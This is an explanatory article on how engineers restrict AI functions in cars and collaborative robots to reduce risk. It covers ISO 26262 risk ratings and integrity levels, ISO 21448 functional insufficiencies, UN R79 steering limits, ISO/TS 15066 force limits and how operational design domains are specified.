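# Restricting AI functions in safety-critical systems: limits on authority, operating conditions and exposure, and what they cost

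## How engineers rate risk and what a restriction can change

A functional restriction is a limit that engineers set on what a technical function may do, or on the conditions in which it may do it, to reduce risk. Restrictions matter for artificial intelligence because a trained component can do well in every test and still fail in a situation that nobody thought to test. If the component steers a car or moves a robot arm beside a worker, its makers can delay its deployment until they have better evidence, or limit its task so that its mistakes do little harm.

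In a lane-keeping system, a camera films the road ahead, a neural network finds the lane markings, and a controller requests the steering torque that would bring the car back towards the middle of the lane. A manufacturer that cannot prove the network finds the markings reliably enough can leave the network as it is and instead cap the torque, cap the speed, allow the function only on roads with good markings, or require the driver to keep watching. These measures affect the risk in quite different ways, and car engineers have a fairly precise vocabulary for the differences.

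### Three ratings

The vocabulary comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's voluntary standard for functional safety (safety from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems). An analyst pairs a hazard (the car steers out of its lane) with a driving situation (medium speed on an undivided highway) and rates the pair for severity, exposure and controllability.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
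|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control: at least 99% of drivers avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability: under 1% of operating time | Normally controllable: 90% to 99% avoid it |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability: 1% to 10% | Difficult or impossible to control: under 90% avoid it |
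| 4 | (no such class) | High probability: over 10% | (no such class) |

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, reproduces the standard's verbal descriptions. The percentages are less firmly established. The study puts E4 at more than 10% of operating time, and Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* infers from the standard's examples that neighbouring classes differ by a factor of ten. Together, these give the exposure bounds above. However, Electronic Design lists the same bounds one class lower, with E1 below 1% and E2 from 1% to 10%, so comparing two ratings requires checking which percentages each one uses. The controllability figures are those commonly used in industry.

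Severity depends largely on speed. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing AI-based driving, uses crash statistics to estimate severity from the change in velocity that a collision causes. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on this kind of hazard analysis, uses a cruder rule. It assigns S3 to a speed difference of 30 km/h or more, S2 to one from 15 up to 30 km/h, and S1 to anything smaller. Collisions with pedestrians or cyclists are rated S3 at any speed.

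Exposure is easy to mistake for a failure rate. It measures how often, or for how much of the time, the car is in a situation where a failure could hurt someone, whether or not anything fails. Black ice on a bridge is more common in Manitoba than in Florida, to borrow Electronic Design's example, so the same car earns a different exposure rating in each place. *STEAM & MoSAFE* keeps the two quantities apart in its arithmetic:

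P(hazardous scenario) = P(situation) × P(misbehaviour, given the situation)

Exposure is the factor P(situation). Suppose a lane-keeping network loses the lane markings once in every 1,000 hours of rain at dusk, and rain at dusk makes up 5% of driving. The network then loses the markings once in every 20,000 hours of driving. If the manufacturer blocks the function in most such weather, so that it runs in rain at dusk for only 0.5% of driving, the rate falls to once in every 200,000 hours, even though the network itself has not improved.

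Controllability is the ability of the people involved, including the driver, passengers and bystanders, to avoid the harm by reacting in time. It does not refer to how well engineers control the AI. A higher C class means lower controllability, and C3 marks situations that people can hardly control at all. A good restriction improves controllability and therefore lowers the C class.

### From the ratings to an integrity level

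Together the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which expresses how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check whatever prevents the hazard. The standard gives the levels in a lookup table, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) condenses into a sum. If no class is zero, an S+E+C of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower sum, or a zero in any class, gives QM (quality management) instead of an ASIL, meaning that ordinary quality processes are enough.

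Adding the class numbers works because they behave roughly like exponents. One step in exposure or controllability represents a factor of ten, so adding classes amounts to multiplying probabilities. Cutting the time at risk tenfold lowers the rating by one letter, and so does a tenfold cut in the share of drivers who fail to recover. Severity steps have no such ratio, so the table relies on a judgement that one step down in injury should count as much as a tenfold cut in exposure.

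Here is the lane-keeping function under increasingly tight limits:

| Design | S | E | C | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on steering or speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Steering capped so that almost every driver can correct it | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| The same cap, with the hazardous situation held under 10% of operating time | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | ASIL A |
| The same cap, no limit on operating time, and speed so low that only light injuries result | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | QM |

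The last row is harder to reach than it looks. By the rule of thumb in *SAFARI*, S1 requires a speed difference below 15 km/h and no pedestrians or cyclists in the way. When a car hits a concrete barrier, the speed difference is the car's full speed, so a system that only crawls in motorway queues might qualify, but one that drives at cruising speed could not. Dropping from D to B requires a much milder restriction, which helps explain the appeal of steering caps.

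An analyst rates each hazard in many situations (Becker and colleagues used 48) and must then assign the worst result to the hazard as a whole. A restriction therefore lowers the hazard's rating only if it lowers the rating in the worst situations. If it makes most situations milder but leaves one at ASIL D, the hazard is still rated ASIL D.

### Who is there to correct the car

Whether a cap on steering helps depends on how the driver and the system share the driving, which the industry describes with a scale of driving automation. A Level 1 system assists with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both while the driver supervises throughout. A Level 3 system drives by itself, but the user must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no driver within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which the manufacturer specifies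 that it works. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

Becker and colleagues rated five hazards of lane centring, the form of lane keeping that steers continuously, at each level. They rated Level 2 twice, once with an engaged driver and once with a disengaged one, because reports of misuse suggested that drivers do not always pay attention. They rated four of the five hazards ASIL B with an engaged driver, but all five ASIL D with a disengaged driver and at every level from 3 upwards. Part of the reason is how long a disengaged driver takes to respond. In one study they cite, the driver began steering about 0.7 seconds after a warning, but other studies found that it took nearer ten seconds for the driver's attention to return to the road. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 25 metres in the shorter time and 360 metres in the longer.

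Excessive steering, where the system itself pushes the car out of its lane, is the exception among the five hazards. Becker and colleagues rated it D even with an engaged driver, but they defined the hazard with no limit on torque. Elsewhere in the study they mention limiting torque, for example to 3 newton-metres in either direction, so that the driver can overpower the system. They did not rate the hazard again with this limit, so the B in the table above assumes that the limit brings controllability to C1. They also note that a system with little torque cannot follow sharp bends. Steering too little is another of the five hazards, so a limit that reduces the risk of excessive steering can increase the risk of steering too little.

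Without a driver, the cap loses most of its value. *On the Application of ISO 26262* puts controllability at C3 for nearly everything from Level 3 up. Becker and colleagues do the same for Levels 4 and 5 as a conservative choice, because the standard gives no clear guidance there. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a replacement for the higher levels. It combines a class for transferability with a penalty for poor predictability, covers control from inside and outside the vehicle, and limits the total to 3. Until something like it enters the standard, designers of driverless vehicles can lower the rating only by reducing severity or exposure. With controllability fixed at 3 and exposure at 4, even a function that can cause only light injuries has a combined score of 8 and is rated B.

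### Hazards without a fault

The analysis so far has covered malfunctions, but a network that overlooks a faded lane marking is usually doing what its training made it do. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that contains the risk ratings, excludes such nominal performance. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functions that are hazardous even when every part works as built. ISO now lists both documents for revision.

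The companion standard is based on a model of cause and effect, which ISO (2022) sets out in its definitions. A functional insufficiency is a gap in specification or capability that can lead to hazardous behaviour, but only when a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the weakness in perception that it exposed.

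For lane keeping, the chain might start when the road surface changes from asphalt to concrete and the markings no longer stand out. The network outputs the wrong position for a lane boundary, the controller requests the wrong torque, and the car drifts. The drift is the hazardous behaviour, but it leads to harm only if there is something to hit, such as a barrier or an oncoming car, and the people involved fail to regain control. ISO treats these two conditions as contributing factors, not as sources of the harm.

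A restriction can break this chain at several points. Keeping the function off roads with poor markings prevents those triggering conditions from reaching the network. A torque limiter reduces the effect of a wrong output on the car's movement. Barriers between the carriageways separate the car from oncoming traffic, a speed cap makes any remaining collision less severe, and an attentive driver can still intervene to prevent harm. None of these measures fixes the insufficiency in the network, so any triggering condition that gets past the limits can still cause a wrong output.

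Relying on the driver also has a weakness. ISO describes a Level 2 highway system that uses a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. For harm to follow, the driver must be inattentive while one condition defeats the camera and another sends the car on a wrong path. That combination is unlikely, but the camera adds a second perception component with its own insufficiencies.

The ASIL ratings A to D do not apply to this analysis. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applied the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 to a Level 3 highway system. A hazardous event needed further work if its severity and controllability classes were both above zero. Developers then set an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. A restriction makes that criterion easier to meet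 or, if it reduces the severity or controllability class to zero, removes the need for further work on the event.

ISO 21448 also lists restriction as a remedy. Clause 8.3, on measures to improve safety, has separate entries for functional restrictions and for handing over authority, alongside entries for modifying the system and addressing misuse. Becker and colleagues report that in the standard's forerunner, functional restriction meant limiting the system's operation or authority in specific use cases, or preventing it from operating in them. Their examples would bar the highway system from reversible lanes without a barrier against oncoming traffic, from roads open to pedestrians and cyclists, and from roads with no markings, no landmarks and no reliable vehicle to follow. These are three of the study's 126 example measures, most of which improve sensors and algorithms.

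They also point to an awkward link between the two standards. A torque limit that engineers add under one standard to protect the driver from an electronic fault counts as a system limitation under the other. Engineers then also have to examine any bend that the car can no longer follow because of that limit.

Limits on operating conditions must also specify what happens when the car reaches the edge of its ODD or ice blocks a sensor. Up to Level 3, the standard response is for the driver or user to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the system itself must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop. ISO compares this with the safe state in ISO 26262, the condition a system enters after a fault.

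### Why AI puts pressure on the scheme

Engineers need to restrict a lane-keeping network partly because they cannot verify it as they verify ordinary code. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes five gaps between machine learning and established safety practice. Engineers cannot write a formal specification of a lane marking for the network to implement, because it learns from examples. Reviewers cannot trace a requirement to the part of the network that fulfils it. Formal verification is computationally intractable for networks that take in images, so engineers cannot test the operating conditions completely. The network always makes some errors on test data, and it makes more on the road. It is also hard to monitor, because its stated confidence does not reliably show when it is wrong. The paper also cites an analysis which found that about 40%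 of software safety methods in the automotive standard do not apply to machine-learning models.

A torque limiter has none of these problems. It can be a few lines of conventional code that an engineer can specify, read and test across its full range. Restriction moves the burden of proof from a component that the established methods fit badly to one that they fit well, which is probably the best general argument for it. The argument is weaker for limits on operating conditions. If a second network has to decide whether the markings are good enough or the fog is too thick, the same five gaps apply to that network.

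ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, is the newest automotive document on the subject. It adapts and extends both earlier standards for AI components, including AI that performs a driving function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. ISO states in the introduction that detailed requirements guaranteeing an acceptably low residual risk (the risk left after all safety measures) are not possible, given the range of applications and the speed of technical change. Manufacturers must instead build an assurance argument for each project, a structured case that the AI in this vehicle is safe enough for this use. Hazard and risk analysis falls outside the document and remains at the level of the whole vehicle, so the document does not change how engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability. Each manufacturer has to argue for its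 own balance between improving the network and narrowing its task.

### Rival ways to restrict

Engineers who agree that the AI's task must be narrowed still disagree about how to do it. The simplest option is a fixed limit, which applies whatever the AI perceives at the time. The manufacturer caps speed, force or torque, or confines the function to certain roads, weather and hours. Such limits affect all three risk ratings, and engineers can examine them before the first car leaves the factory.

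Others would restrict the AI's role instead. It may advise, or handle comfort and efficiency, while a person or a simple conventional system makes the safety-critical decisions. A wrong output can then cause harm only if that person or system, which does not share the network's weaknesses, fails to stop it.

Both approaches apply the limits needed in bad weather even when the weather is clear. The resulting loss of usefulness is the main argument for limits that change during operation. A run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the AI or its surroundings, can tighten the limits in fog and relax them in sunshine. The vehicle then recovers much of the lost usefulness, provided that the monitor correctly detects whether there is fog.

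The remaining approach leaves the function broad and has a person supervise it, as in Level 2 cars. Coverage, the share of driving in which the AI may act, stays high, and the manufacturer need not predict every condition that might cause the network to make mistakes. But nearly all of the reduction in risk then has to come from controllability, which depends on the driver noticing the drift within a second or two, after perhaps an hour in which nothing went wrong.

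## The case for limiting speed, force and control authority

Fixed limits on speed, force and control authority (the largest action a function may command) appeal to engineers who doubt that anyone can predict what a neural network will do in a situation missing from its training. They consider the network's worst possible output and limit the machine so that people can survive that output or easily correct it, which makes the network's error rate much less important.

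### Removing the hazard

Safety engineers called this idea inherently safe design long before machine learning. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, illustrates it with an airship. Filling the airship with a gas other than hydrogen removes the fire hazard, whereas a designer who keeps the hydrogen will always depend on added equipment to prevent ignition. Varshney also takes three other strategies from general safety engineering: safety reserves, such as a structure stronger than its expected load requires; safe fail, as in an electrical fuse; and procedural safeguards, such as audits, training and posted warnings.

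Varshney sought inherent safety in the model itself, by having developers use models that people can interpret and leave out input features with no causal link to the outcome. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) takes the same approach to self-driving cars and surgical robots. The approach is hard to apply to a network that finds lane markings in camera images, because its inputs are pixels and nobody can read its decision rule. Explaining the network afterwards does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the network uses. An engineer who needs the network anyway has to remove the hazard elsewhere, most obviously by limiting the network's power to move the car.

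Varshney's definition of safety supports this step, although the two papers do not take it. The definition requires reducing both risk (the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance of the probabilities themselves). An unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Below that threshold, according to Varshney and Alemzadeh, developers need to minimise only the risk, not the uncertainty. An engineer may be unable to reduce the uncertainty about a network's outputs, but can still reduce the severity of the worst outcome towards the threshold.

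Safe fail offers less protection against surprises than a speed cap does. Its usual form in machine learning is the reject option, in which the model gives no answer when its confidence is low and a person decides instead. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that confidence usually reflects the distance from the boundary between two classes, and that this distance means little in regions with no training examples. Errors are hardest to foresee in those regions. Switching to a backup controller has a similar weakness because something must first detect the trouble, whereas a speed cap works even if nothing has detected it.

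### Speed

A moving car's energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. At 130 km/h it therefore carries (130/60)², or about 4.7, times as much energy as at 60 km/h, the cap on early Level 3 systems. The stopping distance grows almost as steeply:

stopping distance = v × delay + v² / (2 × deceleration)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds before the brakes act and a deceleration of 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, the formula gives these distances:

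| Speed | Energy, compared with 60 km/h | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.25 | 4 m | 6 m | 10 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.7 | 7 m | 16 m | 23 m |
| 60 km/h | 1 | 8 m | 23 m | 31 m |
| 130 km/h | 4.7 | 18 m | 109 m | 127 m |

The total is also the minimum distance at which the network must recognise a stationary obstacle for the car to stop in time. An obstacle at 31 metres looks about four times as tall and four times as wide as it does at 127 metres, so it covers about sixteen times as many pixels. A speed cap therefore makes the network's task easier as well as making its mistakes less harmful. The risk ratings don't reflect this benefit, because none of the three ratings measures how often the network fails.

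Suppose the network recognises a stopped lorry only when the car is 60 metres away. A car travelling at 60 km/h stops with nearly 30 metres to spare, but one travelling at 130 km/h is still doing about 102 km/h when it hits the lorry.

The most useful evidence on pedestrians comes from crash records. Hussain, Feng and colleagues pooled 20 studies in *The Relationship between Impact Speed and the Probability of Pedestrian Fatality during a Vehicle-Pedestrian Crash* (2019) and estimated that a pedestrian's risk of death is 5% at an impact speed of 30 km/h, 10% at 37 km/h, 50% at 59 km/h and 90% at 80 km/h. They found signs of publication bias, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the steep rise between 40 and 80 km/h leaves little doubt that the risk increases with speed.

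Driving more slowly shortens the stopping distance and lowers the speed of any impact. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops about five metres short. A car travelling at 50 km/h hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h, with a risk of death a little under 10%. If the network fails to detect the pedestrian and the car never brakes, the risk of death is 5% at 30 km/h and, on the pooled estimates, about 30% at 50 km/h. The rule of thumb in *SAFARI* puts both collisions in severity class S3, so a city speed cap can save many lives without changing the severity class.

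### Steering that a driver can correct

A car that drifts at motorway speed can kill people even if it drifts gently, so limits on steering mainly improve controllability. The engineer has to find the largest unwanted steering action that ordinary drivers can still correct. In one of ISO's example acceptance criteria, the engineer compares the disturbance from an unwanted lane-keeping intervention with that from a sideways gust of wind. The engineer measures how far a gust that drivers routinely handle pushes the car off its path, then limits the function's authority so that its worst intervention pushes the car no further.

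This method is attractive because there is already evidence that drivers can correct such a disturbance, as they do on windy days. But drivers in a crosswind usually have their hands on the wheel and half expect the next gust, and a gust passes. A network that has misclassified a tar seam as a lane marking may keep steering towards it. The comparison is therefore sound only if the cap also limits how long the intervention lasts, or if the driver is ready to end it.

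Regulators have turned the same reasoning into numbers. UN Regulation 79, which the Australian Government (2018) reproduces in its national steering rule, sets conditions that a vehicle's steering must meet before approval for sale. For a function that keeps the car in its lane, the limits are:

- The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons.
- The sideways acceleration that the manufacturer specifies as the function's maximum may not exceed 3 m/s² for cars and vans, or 2.5 m/s² for buses and heavier lorries.
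- The sideways jerk, the rate at which this acceleration changes, may not exceed 5 m/s³ when averaged over half a second.

The next series of amendments kept all three figures. Their stated purpose is to keep the driver able to steer and to avoid unexpected vehicle behaviour.

The 50-newton force limit ensures that the driver can overpower the system. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, 50 newtons is about 9.5 newton-metres of torque, roughly three times the limit that Becker and colleagues gave as an example. The same regulation allows ordinary steering in a car to require up to 150 newtons in a tight turn at low speed. If drivers can be expected to exert that much force, they have about three times the strength needed to override the system, which is a safety reserve in Varshney's sense.

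The limits on acceleration and jerk give the driver time to react. Suppose the network wrongly commands a turn on a straight road, and the sideways acceleration builds steadily at 5 m/s³ to the full 3 m/s². After 0.7 seconds, the steering reaction time in a study that Becker and colleagues cite, the car is about 0.3 metres off course. It is 0.8 metres off after one second and 2.2 metres after one and a half. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on either side. An alert driver can probably keep the car in its lane, but one who needs half a second longer to react may already be crossing the marking.

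Those distances are the same at any speed, so the regulation limits sideways acceleration rather than wheel angle. A wheel angle that turns a car gently at 50 km/h would send it across the road at 130 km/h. The margin is smaller in a bend, however. If the function is already steering left at 3 m/s² and switches to 3 m/s² to the right, the car accelerates out of its lane at 6 m/s².

Other steering functions have limits that suit their own hazards. A parking function may operate only up to 10 km/h, with a tolerance of 2 km/h. A driver who parks by remote control from outside the car must keep pressing the device and stay within six metres, and the car stops at once if the signal drops. A later version of the regulation limits sideways acceleration during automatic lane changes to 1 m/s² beyond what the bend requires, and limits emergency steering towards a side with no lane marking to a sideways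 shift of 0.75 metres.

A steering cap limits how tight a bend the car can follow at a given speed. The smallest possible radius is v² divided by the sideways acceleration, so a cap of 3 m/s² allows a radius of about 165 metres at 80 km/h and 435 metres at 130 km/h. On tighter bends, the car must slow down or the driver must add steering. The regulation also requires manufacturers to specify a maximum of at least 0.8 m/s² between 100 and 130 km/h, for instance, so they can't reduce the risk by making the function too weak to keep the car in its lane.

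Some in the industry found the 3 m/s² ceiling too low. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, records a proposal to raise it to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 80 km/h, except in heavy rain or in air temperatures of 4 °C or below. A revised version, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, would have let cars exceed 3 m/s² by up to 40% for up to two seconds when a bend tightened unexpectedly, to avoid behaviour that might confuse the driver or the traffic behind. This is a safety argument for more authority, because a function that suddenly reaches its steering limit halfway round a bend leaves the driver to correct the car's course mid-bend.

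Lane support systems that steer more weakly can still suit drivers. *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, by Deylen, reports research for ANCAP, the Australasian car safety rating programme. People were more likely to rate a system poorly if it made large or rapid steering changes, caused strong sideways acceleration or took a lot of force to override. If annoyed drivers switch such systems off, a cap on steering might preserve some of the benefit it appears to give up.

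UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has since opened another route to approval for Level 2 systems, allowing driver assistance that goes beyond the limits of Regulation 79. It replaces detailed requirements for each use with more general ones, and the evidence comes from an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars in service. Manufacturers can therefore offer more capable functions, but approval depends more heavily on a judgement about the whole system, which assessors can avoid when they apply a simple numerical cap.

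### Robots that may touch people

The approach goes further in factory robots than in cars. Industrial arms traditionally work behind fences because a fast steel arm can kill someone. ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, describes an alternative called power and force limiting. The designer assumes that the arm will sometimes hit someone and makes the contact tolerable. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates this material.

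The specification divides the body into regions and gives each a maximum force. The chest and hands each have a limit of 140 newtons if the robot traps the person against something, and 280 newtons for a brief blow from which the person can recoil. The face has a limit of 65 newtons, with no higher allowance for a brief blow. These limits relate to the onset of pain, well short of serious injury.

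A robot controller can enforce a speed more easily than a contact force that has yet to occur, so the engineer converts one into the other. The method treats the struck body region as a spring with stiffness k, which absorbs an energy of F²/2k by the time the force reaches F. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m(body) + 1/m(robot)

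Here m(body) is the effective mass of the body region, and m(robot) is half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the load it carries. For an arm with 30 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load, m(robot) is 20 kg. The specification assumes a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre for the chest, so a limit of 280 newtons permits about 0.49 metres per second. The same limit permits 1.3 metres per second for a hand, which weighs only 0.6 kg and recoils when struck. If the hand is resting on a table and cannot recoil, the lower limit of 140 newtons applies and the full m(robot) of 20 kg counts, which reduces the permitted speed to about 0.11 metres per second.

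The permitted speed therefore depends on where a worker might be standing and what might be behind the worker's hand. A lighter arm helps only modestly, since halving m(robot) to 10 kg raises the permitted speed for the chest to just 0.63 metres per second.

Limiting speed makes tasks take longer. Suppose a task needs two one-metre movements and four seconds of gripping and placing. Ignoring acceleration, the cycle takes 5.3 seconds at 1.5 metres per second and 8.1 seconds at the chest limit of 0.49 metres per second, which is about 50% longer. The percentage increase would be greater in tasks where movement takes up more of the cycle.

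Part of that loss may come from the formula. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2021), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, drove two commercial collaborative arms against a measuring device and found that impact forces could vary by more than 100% within one robot's workspace. Forces were lower at points farther from the base and at greater heights. The standard formula overestimated the force in some places, which makes cycles needlessly long, and underestimated it in others, which is dangerous. Measuring forces at the actual workplace can allow the robot to move faster in some places, and it can also show that a calculated speed limit is too high.

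Limiting a robot arm's speed and force is perhaps the best example of making the worst output survivable. If a learned controller swings the arm in an unexpected direction, the limits protect the worker even if they don't notice or react. But the calculation behind these limits assumes blunt contact. A force that is tolerable from a padded gripper can cause a deep wound if the gripper is holding a blade, so the limits have to account for the tool and the workpiece as well as the arm.

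### Hazards with no integrity level

Limits on speed and authority can lower a hazard's rating to QM, for which ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality processes. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and two colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that many engineers infer too much from that rating. They describe a Level 2 function that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception network checks whether the car is on a suitable road. On a similar road close to a motorway, the network misidentifies the road as the motorway, so the system offers the function and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

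The analysis rates this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, which gives a rating of QM, so ISO 26262, the standard for faults, requires no safety measures for the component beyond normal quality management. The analysis also treats the driver as responsible for using the function only where it is allowed. But the hazard arises without a fault, so it falls under ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, which requires the developer to assess the residual risk because severity and controllability are both above zero.

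The example shows that the two analyses can disagree, but not how dangerous the function is, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. The requirements they derive show how much safety work a function rated QM can still need. The network must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours, or one in 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. Their illustrative safety target is one undesired event in a million kilometres, so other safeguards would have to make all but one in a thousand of the false classifications harmless.

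This objection applies to a manufacturer who caps steering and speed until the rating reaches QM and then stops examining the network. In the lane-keeping example, the last row of the table reached QM with S1 and C1. Both are still above zero, so people can still get hurt, but under that rating no one is required any longer to find out how often that happens.

But the objection is weaker against the limit itself. A steering cap restrains a wrong command whether it came from a broken chip, a misread marking or a car on the wrong road. Neither it nor the speed cap requires anyone to know that the car is on the wrong road. Engineers can set the steering cap without listing the triggering conditions, which matters because the conditions they leave out are the ones that cause surprises. In the hands-off example, the driver needs extra time to grasp the wheel, so the steering cap provides less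 safety and the speed cap has to provide more.

This reply holds only if the limiter is independent of the AI. Suppose the function may drive at 130 km/h on motorways and 60 km/h elsewhere, and the same perception network decides which road the car is on. The mistake that activates the function then also raises its speed limit, so the limit gives no protection when it is needed. An independent limiter sits between the network and the steering motor or brakes and cannot be bypassed. It takes its measurements from other sensors, such as those on the wheels, and keeps working if the network's computer fails. ISO 26262 allows a manufacturer to assign a higher integrity level to such a limiter than to the component behind it, if the manufacturer can show that the two are sufficiently independent.

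Even with a perfect limiter, a small wrong command can stay under every limit and still do harm if it lasts. A sideways acceleration of 0.3 m/s², a tenth of the limit for cars, moves the car 3.75 metres in five seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. The cap gives the driver several seconds to respond, but this helps only if the driver is watching.

The other kind is a failure to act. A limiter doesn't help here, because it can only reduce commands that the system issues. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian and requests no braking, a cap on braking force has no effect, and if the request comes late, a cap on emergency braking can make it less effective. A lower speed reduces the harm from both wrong actions and missing ones, so the case for capping speed is stronger than the case for limiting steering or braking, although speed caps add more to journey time.

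## The case for limiting where, when and how often the AI operates

A steering cap makes a network's mistakes less harmful but no less frequent. Engineers who prefer to limit operating conditions also want fewer mistakes, so they run the AI only in conditions they have tested. A narrower domain contains fewer conditions that trigger mistakes. For example, a car restricted to motorways won't encounter a zebra crossing half hidden by a delivery van. The same amount of testing also provides better evidence about a smaller domain, so a thousand hours of driving are much better evidence about a single bus route than about a whole country.

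Limiting where, when and how often the AI operates can also prevent failures to act, which a limiter on steering or braking cannot do. If a network tends to miss pedestrians in heavy rain, not letting it drive then prevents those misses.

### When the evidence runs out

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains why developers may have no choice. They cannot specify the correct output for every camera image, so Burton writes the safety requirement as a contract:

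for every input i: if A(i) is true, then G(i, M(i)) must be true

A stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions, M(i) is the system's output for input i, and G is the guarantee that the output must meet, such as finding every pedestrian within stopping distance. The contract requires nothing for inputs that violate A, so adding "no heavy rain" to the assumptions makes the contract easier for the same network to fulfil.

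Nobody can prove such a contract for all possible images, so in practice developers work with a probability. Among the inputs that satisfy A, weighted by how often each occurs, the share that meets the guarantee must reach an acceptance criterion. Some invented figures for a pedestrian detector show what a restriction can do to that share:

| Conditions | Share of inputs | Failures per million inputs |
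|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 90% | 1 |
| Rain or darkness, but not both | 9% | 10 |
| Rain and darkness together | 1% | 1,000 |

The average is 11.8 failures per million. Without the last row it is 1.8, so excluding that 1% of the operation cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than six. The reduction is this large only because the failures are concentrated in that 1%. If they were spread evenly over all conditions, excluding 1% of the operation would leave the failure rate unchanged.

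Burton notes that nobody can fully characterise how often each input occurs in a domain as complex as road traffic, so every measured failure rate is an approximation, and a stricter target requires a closer approximation. Burton therefore combines measured failure rates with evidence from analysis of the model's weaknesses, safeguards that act during operation, and changes to the design. The developer repeats the cycle until the safety argument is convincing. For many applications, Burton expects that the developer will have to narrow the range of scenarios or lower the availability that the function must achieve to reach that point.

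Availability is the share of time the function must be ready for use. An operator who promises a shuttle service on 99% of days can cancel it for bad weather on only three or four days a year, so the network must handle nearly all local weather. At 90%, the operator can cancel on 36 days.

Restricting the AI's operation matters most for errors that cannot be caught later. Burton points out that some missed detections may have no effective safeguard during operation, so more of the safety has to come from the design. Burton's design measures include redefining the operating context, improving the training data and choosing a different model.

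This expectation rests on reasoning, not experiment. Burton's worked example, a pedestrian detector, includes no failure rates and does not compare a wide domain with a narrow one. The expectation is still hard to dismiss, because a developer who rejects it has to produce convincing evidence for the wide domain.

### How to write an ODD

An instruction to drive "only in good conditions" is too vague to test. ISO (2023) provides a common vocabulary in ISO 34503, a standard for specifying the operational design domain of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. It sorts the attributes of the driving environment into three groups:

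- **Scenery** covers everything that stays in place, such as zones, lanes, road surfaces, junctions and roadworks. Traffic lights and movable bridges belong here too.
- **Environmental conditions** are weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

The developer then writes statements that include values, exclude them, or allow them under a condition. ASAM, an association that standardises data formats for vehicle development and testing, has drafted OpenODD, a computer-readable language for such statements. One of its example rules permits driving in heavy rain only at speeds up to 60 km/h, and another bars driving on the motorway whenever it rains. Every situation must fall either inside or outside the domain, so "heavy rain" needs a measurable threshold. One of ASAM's examples defines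 it as more than 5 mm of rain per hour with drops more than 1 mm across.

An ODD describes what engineers designed the vehicle to handle, whereas the operational domain (OD) is the world it could encounter. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines both as sets. If the attributes can take values from the sets D₁ to Dₙ, then:

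OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

ODD = all combinations in the OD that satisfy the specification

In Shakeri's example, the road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and pedestrians can be present or absent, so the OD has 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. If a system may drive only on motorways without pedestrians, its ODD contains one of them. Shakeri then adds speed, with a limit of 60 km/h. Both sets become infinite because speed is continuous, but the ODD is still a subset of the OD.

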